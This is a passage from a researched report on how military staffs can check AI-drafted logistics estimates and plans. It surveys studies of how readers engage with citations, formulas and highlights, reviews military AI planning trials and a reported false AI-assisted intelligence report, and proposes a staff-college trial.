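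Low click rates seem to be normal. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time with every chatbot it tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. People were satisfied with the answers even when a system's references were less accurate.

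Putting the evidence on the same page as the estimate may help readers check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports that people used sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the AI's output than they do with the usual external links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which reviews earlier work on chatbot sources, notes that people engage more with evidence in a drop-down panel.

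The order of the evidence can also matter. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people reached the right verdict 94 per cent of the time when they could read sentences in order of usefulness and stop when satisfied, compared with 74 per cent when they had a fixed selection of sentences, which was often insufficient. They read about 2.5 sentences of the ranked list on average, compared with the minimum of 1.9 they needed. An estimate could therefore show the most relevant line first and let the reader open the lines around it.

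### Linking each entry to a passage

These results are another reason to put a source passage, rather than a model's explanation, next to each claim and planning factor. A link to the whole document is still useful, but the officer shouldn't have to open it to see the relevant line.

Software should copy the passage from the document, because a language model might misquote it. Jain and colleagues told people that the quoted text in their display was guaranteed to come from the web page but might still be irrelevant or untrustworthy. A headquarters can guarantee that each quotation comes from the file by having a program compare the two, character by character. The officer must still decide whether a 2019 table applies.

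The software's search should also start from the question that the entry answers, without the draft's figure. Irons and colleagues instead retrieved the paragraphs that shared the most words with the AI's answer and the question. If a draft used the idling rate by mistake, a search for "30 gallons an hour" could find the line on idling, and a tired officer might take the matching number as confirmation. A search for "fuel consumption cross-country" would be more likely to find the correct figure of 60.

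Some entries will have no passage. The software should leave the space blank and mark it clearly, because a weakly related passage could make an unsupported number look well founded. The officer can also start checking at the blanks. In the water estimate, a blank would have appeared beside the 4 gallons if the model had taken that figure from its training data.

### Recalculating by a second route

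A passage can confirm a rate, but it cannot show that the rate, the hours and the list of vehicles together give a sensible total. The staff can check the total by calculating it again from different information.

Asking the model whether it is sure does not provide outside evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, notes that a link lets a user inspect evidence, while a request for confirmation can send the user back to the system that made the claim. Rerunning the same spreadsheet does not provide outside evidence either, because it will repeat any wrong input.

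A good second way to check the fuel estimate is to compare it with the company's recorded fuel use. The draft's total is 8,400 gallons before the reserve. Suppose records show that the fuel point issued 9,300 gallons to the whole company for its last 10-hour move over similar ground. If the draft had used the idling rate, its total would have been 4,200 gallons, less than half the recorded amount, and the officer would have known at once that something was wrong.

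The comparison is useful even when the rate is right. The remaining gap of 900 gallons is fuel that the support vehicles burned, which the draft doesn't mention. The total from the fuel point includes every vehicle that drew fuel, listed or not. The record would not reveal the missing detour, because it also covers only 10 hours of driving.

How much a second calculation helps depends on how often it repeats the draft's mistakes. Let p be the chance that the draft's figure is wrong, and s the share of those errors that the second calculation repeats. Comparing the two then exposes an error with probability

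p × (1 − s).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 drafts contain a wrong total. If a second run of the same model repeats eight of those errors, comparing the two runs reveals only two. If the fuel records match only one of the wrong totals, comparing the drafts with the records reveals nine. The records can also be a poor guide, for example because the last move was over easier ground. If that happens in one case in ten, about nine of the 90 correct drafts will differ from the records, so about half the differences will be false alarms.

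The two totals will rarely match exactly, so the staff needs to decide beforehand which gaps to investigate. Four trucks carry 10,000 gallons, so a gap matters if one total is above that and the other is below it. Without such a rule, people may react to any mismatch. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied people checking articles based on data. Participants gained confidence when an AI and manual tools agreed, but quickly lost it when the numbers differed, even if both supported the same conclusion. Losing confidence makes sense when the gap would change the decision, but agreement is reassuring only if the tools don't share data or a mistaken assumption.

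The officer should ideally make the second calculation before seeing the draft's total. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's mistaken advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. An officer who already knows that the draft says 4,200 gallons may look for a past move that used about that much, and will probably find one.

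## How structure can make a wrong estimate more convincing

A fuel estimate that comes with a spreadsheet and a list of assumptions looks more careful than a single sentence, even to an officer who reads neither. That impression was reasonable when people built estimates by hand, because a table with a source for every rate took hours, and someone who spent that long on it would probably have noticed a glaring mistake. A language model can fill in the same table in seconds, whether or not the rates are right, so the table is now much weaker evidence of care.

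Readers may still find the structure reassuring. They can get so absorbed in the detail that they overlook an odd input. They can take an exact number to mean that somebody knows it exactly, or assume that because anyone could check the document, somebody has. The evidence for these effects is uneven and comes from apartment prices, quiz answers and school problems.

### Detail that hides an odd input

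Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw a statistical model's predictions of New York apartment prices and then gave their own estimates. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its formula, which in the simpler of two versions added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both groups got the same predictions for the same apartments.

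Most of the apartments were ordinary, and for those, people who saw the simple formula followed the model about as closely as people who didn't. The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, which made it far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't (p = 0.003), and the researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

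Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information. In their fourth experiment, half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference. Among those who didn't, the formula again made estimates worse.

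A formula with two rates seems too short to overload anyone, and the longer version with eight didn't clearly make the mistakes harder to catch. The formula may instead have drawn attention to the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and away from whether anybody would build such an apartment. The effect of the message fits either explanation, but they lead to different advice. An officer who follows 620 × 5 × 4 × 1.1 through the water sheet may forget that the battalion is going to a desert, because the sheet has no cell for the climate. If attention is the problem, adding that cell might help, but deleting rows won't.

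These experiments predate language models that could draft an estimate, and the model in them was a simple formula with fixed rates. More recent evidence on language models is less exact. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. But the type of task and the rating method also changed with each round, so density may not be the cause.

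### Exact numbers and formulas

People tend to take an exact number as a sign of confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested this in a 2014 study. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants thought that people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" were more confident than those who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of items using advisers' suggestions, such as $60 or $63, then chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds. They preferred the more precise advisers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that this preference reflects how confident an adviser seems, which may have little to do with expertise.

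The preference is reasonable, because Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates under uncertainty tend to be more accurate. For example, someone who gives a distance as 2,611 miles has probably looked it up.

Multiplying rough inputs can produce a figure that looks more precise than they are. The fuel estimate came to 9,240 gallons, but if the tanks' real consumption could be anywhere from 50 to 70 gallons an hour, the requirement is between 7,700 and 10,780 gallons. The company might need four fuel trucks or five, and the commander couldn't see that from the 9,240 figure alone. Using a spreadsheet makes this slightly worse, because it returns every digit however rough the inputs are.

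A staff could print "about 9,000 gallons, possibly as many as 10,800" in the text and keep 9,240 in the sheet. But readers would then have to open the sheet to work backwards from the total and find, say, a reserve that nobody listed.

Precision does not always make a number more convincing. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that exact numbers stop influencing people who doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty, and *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* makes a similar exception for precision that seems unwarranted. An officer who has caught a model inventing a figure may therefore pay little attention to how many digits the next figure has. This research is mostly about advice from people, and officers may react differently to software.

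Mathematics can impress people even when it means nothing. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one abstract, with an equation that made no sense there.

| Field of degree | People | Average change in rating with the equation |
|---|---|---|
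| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | +4.7 points |

The overall effect is small, and the result for people with scientific degrees does not rule out a rise of up to about three points. Eriksson suggests that the other participants lacked the training to judge the equation, but he did not test that explanation.

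In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues reported a related finding, that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts. A 2024 study by Väth and colleagues repeated the test with 430 people online and found a much weaker effect, according to Psych Safety, a website that summarises research. Eriksson's effect might also turn out to be smaller than first reported.

Most officers can follow a fuel formula that multiplies four numbers, but the nested formulas in a large workbook are harder to understand. For those, it seems sensible to choose a reviewer who can read them, since anyone else can judge only the sheet's general appearance.

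### Highlights and citations that nobody has checked

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether colour could help people check a language model's reasoning. In its method, highlighted chain of thought, the model marks the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them, and the screen shows these marks in colour. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the rest saw the same text without them.

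| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |

Students with highlights were faster, but they missed 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent for students without highlights. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time, according to a rough test that uses the published averages and spreads and assumes the two groups were the same size. The gain on right answers could easily be due to chance.

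Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right far more than half the time, and estimate that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy in practice. By the figures in the table, this is true whenever the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. But overall accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed errors. Suppose five of an estimate's 100 entries are wrong. With highlights, the reviewer raises about five fewer false alarms and misses about one more error. If each false alarm takes 10 minutes to look into, the highlights save about 80 minutes in all, including the time saved by faster reading. This is worthwhile if a missed error takes up less than about an hour and a half of staff time, but not if the missed error is the wrong fuel rate, which takes up 20 hours.

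The method also made the models more accurate, which offsets part of the harm. Across 17 sets of questions, two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models averaged 87.2 per cent accuracy with it and 85.4 per cent without. If the students' detection rates applied to those questions, a reader would miss about six wrong answers per hundred questions with highlights and four without. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the students' lower detection rate comes more from the display than from the model.

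The coloured displays that Zhou and colleagues tested did help students find errors, but the displays had other useful features, and the students saw mostly wrong solutions, which would make most people more careful. Colour may also have meant something different to the students in the highlighting experiment. It showed only that the model had linked two phrases, but a student could easily think it meant the phrases agreed.

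If a staff wants to colour the figures in an estimate, ordinary software should therefore do it, and only where a figure matches its source. Even then, the software would colour an idling rate of 30 gallons an hour, because the data sheet lists that number.

Citations can reassure people in a similar way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results, and others were random results from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

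Participants could see a citation's web address by pointing the mouse at it, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10 per cent. When they looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one without citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). Looking therefore seems to have removed the false reassurance, though the people who looked may have been suspicious already. Ding and colleagues also measured trust, not how many errors people missed.

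### Whether anyone opens the sheet

However, a list or a sheet also makes an estimate easier to check, and in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check. A written assumption also stays on the page, so if the first reader accepts the idling rate, an officer at the next headquarters up may still question it. If the tanks run dry early, the staff can find the 30-gallon figure and correct the next day's estimate.

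But a later reader can catch the error only by opening the sheet. Suppose three more officers receive the estimate, and each would recognise the wrong rate 60 per cent of the time if they looked. If each officer opens the sheet half the time, the chance that at least one catches the error is 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)³, or about 66 per cent. If each opens it one time in ten, the chance is about 17 per cent. Both figures are too high, because people tend to miss the same errors, and the others may see the first officer's signature and decide they needn't look.

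The largest record of what people open comes from web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. An AI-written summary appeared for about 18 per cent of searches. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

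The 1 per cent is approximate, because Chapekis and colleagues collected the summaries the following month and counted only the first three sources in each. Most searches also matter much less than a fuel estimate, and someone looking up when a shop closes has little reason to check the source. The 12 students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* had more reason to check, because the researchers had asked them to judge whether each answer was accurate, but they still clicked on few references. The study was small, but it suggests that telling people to check is not enough.

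People also don't spend long on the sources they do look at. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of showing sources to people who were writing essays with a chatbot. When a source popped up under the mouse, people read for an average of seven seconds at a time. The study suggests that people read more often when they had to expand the source deliberately. The display made no difference to the number of citations in the finished essays.

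Evidence on spreadsheet formulas is harder to find, and the closest comparison is probably program code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts in which scientists described how they check AI-written code.

| What the scientists reported doing | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code to see whether it works | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
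| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot of the results | 16.2% |
| Consulting a manual, published work or reference code | 8.9% |
| Comparing the output with an earlier result | 7.5% |

These are self-reports, so some people probably did more than they mentioned and others less. If officers behave the same way, about half would check that the water sheet calculates without an error message, one in five would read the formulas, and fewer than one in ten would look up the 4 gallons. Only the last group would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

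Whether readers open the formulas also depends on their skill. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites a study of 22 analysts in which those comfortable with code examined it directly, while others preferred prose explanations or went back to the original data. Attaching a spreadsheet to every estimate may therefore mainly help officers who already work with spreadsheets.

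The *AI fluency index* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that people gave more instructions but questioned the result less when a model produced a finished document, a program or an interactive tool instead of ordinary conversation. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. These conversations made up 12.3 per cent of the nearly 10,000 in the sample, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less*.

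The differences are small, and Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that the data show only a correlation. Chat records also can't show whether someone later checked the document line by line. Still, the drop is largest for missing context, which is worrying for estimates because omissions, such as the support vehicles, are already the hardest errors to notice in a tidy format.

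### Ways to make people look

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied two remedies, and the message about unusual apartments is the better tested because they chose at random who would see it. A similar warning in the water sheet might read, "This rate is for a temperate climate, and the order gives a desert destination." It takes only seconds to read, but somebody has to work out when it should appear. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual and showed the message only for those. A headquarters would need software that compares the inputs with the order and with earlier estimates. The software would miss any problem its programmers hadn't anticipated, and if it flagged too many ordinary entries, officers would probably stop reading the warnings.

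The other remedy is to have people make their own estimate first. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before they saw the model's predictions. When they revised their prices, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. This is encouraging, but other differences from the earlier experiments could also explain it. People had practised on three apartments instead of ten, and they could see their first price while they made their final one.

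This remedy ran into a problem in a small trial run, where people priced one apartment, saw the model's prediction for it, and went on to the next. Those who could see the simple formula began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula's rates. An officer who uses the same water sheet every day may likewise come to assume 4 gallons per soldier, and an estimate the officer makes from memory would then repeat the sheet's mistake. The unit's recent water records would be a better basis for the first estimate.

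Estimating first also takes time. In the fuel example, raising the detection rate for the consumption rate by one percentage point saves 1.2 minutes on average. A five-minute estimate therefore saves time overall if it raises the detection rate by more than about four points, which seems achievable. But five minutes on each of 60 entries would take five hours, so the staff should estimate first only for the few figures that could change the plan.

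Asking the reader a question about an input would be quicker, but it is unclear whether this helps. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who had to name an assumption behind the AI's plan did not do significantly better than people who did no exercise. Whether a question helps may depend largely on what it asks. An officer can tick a box marked "consumption rate verified" without looking at anything, and the tick then reassures the next reader as well. The officer has to open the data sheet to answer "Which operating mode does the source give for this rate?", unless the estimate already contains the answer.

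Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's formula until somebody asks for it, but they did not test this. Hiding the formula might keep it from distracting people, but if officers open sheets as rarely as people open citations, hardly anyone would see the formula. A staff can check this by having the software record whether each officer opened the sheet before signing the estimate. Officers may open a sheet without reading it, so the staff should compare these records with the number of planted mistakes each officer catches.

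## What military trials and a false intelligence report show about checking

American officers have tried AI in at least six planning trials since 2024. The published accounts include many figures on how fast the tools produce a draft, but none on how many errors officers caught or how long they spent checking. Other military reports also lack figures on errors and checking time. According to the Modern War Institute, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI to write three operations orders in about 23 hours each. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes software meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

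| Trial | Structured material | Who judged, and against what | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force sprint, autumn 2025 | Briefing data that one vendor had standardised | Unnamed evaluators, against an undefined standard of "viability" | 3% of the best tool's plans, of unknown kinds |
| Earlier Air Force sprint, 2025 | Fixed sets of targets, aircraft and weapons | Unnamed evaluators | Subtle ones, such as the wrong sensor for the weather |
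| Army staff college, mission analysis | Separate lists of facts, assumptions, tasks and risks | An unnamed rater, against a human staff's briefing | Missing maps and risk assessments |
| Army staff college, wargame | Reference documents and some of the prompts | The staff, against their own judgement | Results that favoured friendly forces |
| Marine Corps staff college | None reported | Students, in surveys about their own use | None |
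| Army War College | None reported | Players, against the limits set by the game | A plan that ignored those limits |

### The Air Force sprints

The trial known for its 97 per cent viable plans took place in downtown Las Vegas, at an unclassified site belonging to a unit from Nellis Air Force Base. Henley gives the Air Force's own account of it in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. American, Canadian and British operators tried planning tools from six companies and an Air Force team. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool. Henley gives no figures for the others, and does not explain what made a plan viable, who decided, or how many plans they rated.

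The human planners, whose plans were viable 48 per cent of the time, were at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that he had deliberately put them under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One planner was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but people forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tool worked from a version its vendor had cleaned up. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

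The trial did not test whether operators could tell the machine's good plans from its bad ones. The human planners presumably thought their own plans would work, but about half would not have, so under the same pressure they might overlook similar faults in a machine's plan. They would probably do better with more time and the briefing documents open.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but some of the best tool's plans still failed. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude reported that in an earlier sprint the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and he described the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The later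 trial was a weak test for such errors because its simulation could not fully represent weather, and people had to introduce closed airfields and delays by hand.

Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the earlier tools were about as accurate as people. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so that algorithm accounted for more than two-thirds of the invalid ones. A staff should ask its reviewers to record why each entry was wrong, because correcting one cause may remove most of the errors.

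Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, checking one vendor's output would take more than 100 hours. No staff would do that, so a program would have to reject solutions that break fixed limits, such as an aircraft's range, and pass a handful of the rest to an officer.

### Experiments at the Army's staff college

Mission analysis is the planning step in which a staff works out its tasks, its resources and the enemy's situation. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) compared two groups of students doing this step at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students worked mostly by hand, and two set up AI agents, which are language models with assigned roles and reference documents. One agent wrote running estimates and listed facts, assumptions, tasks and risks separately. A second described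 the enemy and the terrain, a third combined the results, and a fourth turned them into a briefing.

The human staff took about five hours. The two students took two hours, spending half that time setting up the agents and half generating the products. Weist and Kepley list no time for checking, so any time spent on it would reduce the three hours saved.

They rated the AI's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. This score measures similarity, not accuracy. The same wrong fuel rate in both briefings would have raised it, and a student mistake that the AI avoided would have lowered it. Weist and Kepley do not report how many of the AI's facts or assumptions were wrong.

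Weist and Kepley compared the AI's briefing with the human one and found that the AI's lacked risk assessments, which they attributed to gaps in the agents' instructions. But a headquarters will rarely have a second staff to prepare a briefing for comparison.

The agent that wrote the briefing worked only from the other agents' output, without access to the original orders. If the first agent had miscopied a headcount, the briefing agent could not have checked it against the order. Weist and Kepley report no such mistake, but anyone who copies this arrangement should keep each figure's source attached to it through to the final slide.

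*Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, describes a wargame at the same college in which a model judged the outcome of each turn. For the first plan, the staff gave the model a detailed prompt listing every friendly action. The results consistently favoured friendly forces, and people often had to intervene. For the second plan, the staff ran the detailed prompt alongside a shorter one with only the main effort and key tasks, and found the shorter prompt's results far more realistic. Weist and colleagues think the detail limited the model's reasoning. Describing one side's actions at length may also have tilted the results towards that side. The finding concerns the structure of the prompt, and a structured answer might have no such effect.

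In the third turn, three friendly companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model left the friendly force with 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy with 40 per cent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked the model to explain. Its answer cited the full air and artillery support available. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support.

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
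|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the model's original logic was sound. But the reruns show only that its answer changed in a sensible direction when the level of support changed. A model that overestimated friendly strength by 20 points every time could produce the same pattern. To check the 75 per cent, somebody would have had to open the doctrinal tables the model claimed to have used and repeat the calculation, and Weist and colleagues don't describe anyone doing this.

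The exercise was still useful, because the staff discovered that they had been assuming only marginal support. If the model had listed "air support: effective" and "artillery: effective" beside its answer, they could have seen the disagreement immediately. This is the closest any of the six trials came to testing stated assumptions, but it is one episode, and nobody compared it with a turn in which the assumptions were visible from the start.

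### Who uses the tool and who can judge it

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students could use a language model in four of the five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students were more likely to use it outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener on it when he played a logistics or information planner. This is a sensible way to start an unfamiliar job, but it meant the students who relied on the model most were the least able to recognise a wrong fuel rate.

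In the final exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found the model's answers redundant. An expert gains little from an answer that repeats what they already know, but they can check it quickly. A headquarters could therefore let an inexperienced officer produce the draft, as long as a specialist reviews it.

Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and the vendor's records of how often students used the tool. Students who kept using it in the later planning steps reported better answers, but they had chosen to continue, and nobody scored the answers. The article recommends requiring teams to bring in AI output at fixed points, including the risk assessment. Teams would then have more output to check, so a college that tries this should also measure their checking.

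Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a clearer failure from a game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, an AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan, and the result looked reasonable. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan ignored the limits on their resources. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team might have noticed the problem before play began if they had used a sheet listing what the plan needed beside what they had, and if somebody had filled in the second column from the game's documents.

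In another exercise that month, students wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed at the end. This suggests that people and a model working from the same documents can overlook the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf take it as evidence that language models cannot reason about problems without precedent, but it is weak evidence for that, because the students missed Taiwan too and the scenario did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the findings from both exercises anecdotal.

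Donovan also could not calculate or reason about geography, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, so these trials may exaggerate how often a model will make such mistakes today. None of the trials measured whether officers have become better at catching these mistakes.

### A false report in the standard format

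In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report and sent the report out.

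Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks, if any, took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

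The case shows that a false claim in an official format can get as far as an armed operation. Readers may have trusted the report partly because they were used to relying on reports that looked like it. But the case does not test any of the three designs. The public accounts do not show whether the report listed its sources or separated the identification of the cargo from the rest of the analysis. They also do not show what evidence the officials used to find the mistake. A link to the manifest might have exposed the error sooner, or the manifest might have been too ambiguous to help.

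Using AI to format the text could have removed any doubt in the chatbot's first answer while making it sound like an official report. Nobody has reported that this happened. A staff can guard against it by having the software copy the claim, its source and any stated doubt into the final document unchanged.

US officials told CNN there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. Another source said the false intelligence report was not an isolated case, though the public accounts give no count of similar errors.

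### What the rules require

US Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires sourcing information in every distributed version of the products it covers, with some exceptions. Analysts can use citations, descriptions of individual sources and a summary of the sources as a whole. It is not public whether the directive applied to the report on the Chinese ship.

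Another standard, signed in December 2024, covers citations of public and commercial information, including information from AI services, according to Federal News Network. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released it in March 2025 (ODNI, 2025). *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a guide from the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's example of a citation for generative AI. The example includes the platform's name and the text of the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

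With that information, a reader knows that an AI wrote the passage and what the analyst asked it to do. But the reader cannot verify the history of Beijing from the prompt, and entering it again may produce a different answer. To check the history, the reader needs the National Geographic articles, assuming the AI did not invent them.

Both rules cover intelligence products, so they would not normally apply to logistics estimates. For those, planning doctrine already requires assumptions to be valid and necessary, whoever writes the draft. The Army also tells its people to verify generative AI output before using it and to label documents that contain it, which usefully warns readers but does not help them find a wrong number.

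A more specific example prompt, in an American military publication from 2026, tells the model to cite the documents it has received, and to stop and ask if information is missing or contradictory. For the water estimate, this might have produced a question about the climate instead of an unstated assumption of 4 gallons. But this is advice on writing prompts, and the model may not follow the prompt. None of these rules requires a staff to list its planning factors separately or have a program calculate the figures.

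### The missing trial

A staff college could test whether such a requirement would help by giving officers a limited time to check estimates that contain known errors. The estimates might cover fuel, water, ammunition and road movement, with each written in four formats: ordinary prose as a model drafts it; prose that includes every input and source; a list of claims, assumptions and planning factors; and a spreadsheet with a short text. Including the fuller prose would help show whether a list does better than the ordinary draft only because it contains more information.

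Every officer would review all four estimates, each in a different format. Nobody would see the same estimate twice, so nobody could use one version to find the errors in another.

| Group | Fuel | Water | Ammunition | Road movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary prose | Full prose | List | Spreadsheet |
| 2 | Full prose | List | Spreadsheet | Ordinary prose |
| 3 | List | Spreadsheet | Ordinary prose | Full prose |
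| 4 | Spreadsheet | Ordinary prose | Full prose | List |

Officers will get tired, so the order in which they review the estimates should vary too. They should have the source documents and half an hour for each estimate. Half an hour is too short to check 40 entries properly, so they would have to choose what to check, as they do in a headquarters.

The four estimates could contain zero, one, three and four errors, so that officers could not guess how many to look for. The earlier trials suggest realistic errors, such as a plan that needs more trucks than the unit has, a missing risk or a rate that does not fit the weather. About half should be omissions, which are the hardest errors to find in any format. Experts with no time limit should first agree on which entries are wrong, and the companies that sell the tools should not help choose the errors.

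With 19 officers in each group, 76 in all, each format would produce 19 × (0 + 1 + 3 + 4) = 152 chances to catch an error, about the 150 needed to detect a rise from 66 to 80 per cent. The 76 omissions in each format would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to a little over 40 per cent, but not a much smaller one. These figures depend on the chances being independent. Since some officers are better checkers than others, the college should work out the final number of officers after a small trial run.

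The reviews would take 152 hours of officers' time. A college could spare that time, since 14 students working five hours on one mission analysis already use 70 hours. Participants would also need some training. Before one wargame at the Army's staff college, students and faculty had two hours of instruction, including how to override the AI, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

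The researchers should record the errors each officer finds, the correct entries the officer marks as wrong, the time taken and the sources opened. Officers should be able to describe omissions in their own words, because an omission has no entry to mark. They should also say how many trucks they would send, because an officer might find a rounding error and still send too few.

The main weakness of this design is that it contains only eight different errors. If five of them happen to be the kind that a spreadsheet makes easier to find, the spreadsheet will look more useful than it is, and testing more officers will not correct that. The college should repeat the trial with new estimates and new errors. Officers would also know that they were looking for mistakes, so a later trial could plant a few in an ordinary planning exercise, where students have a plan to finish and may not think to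 check.
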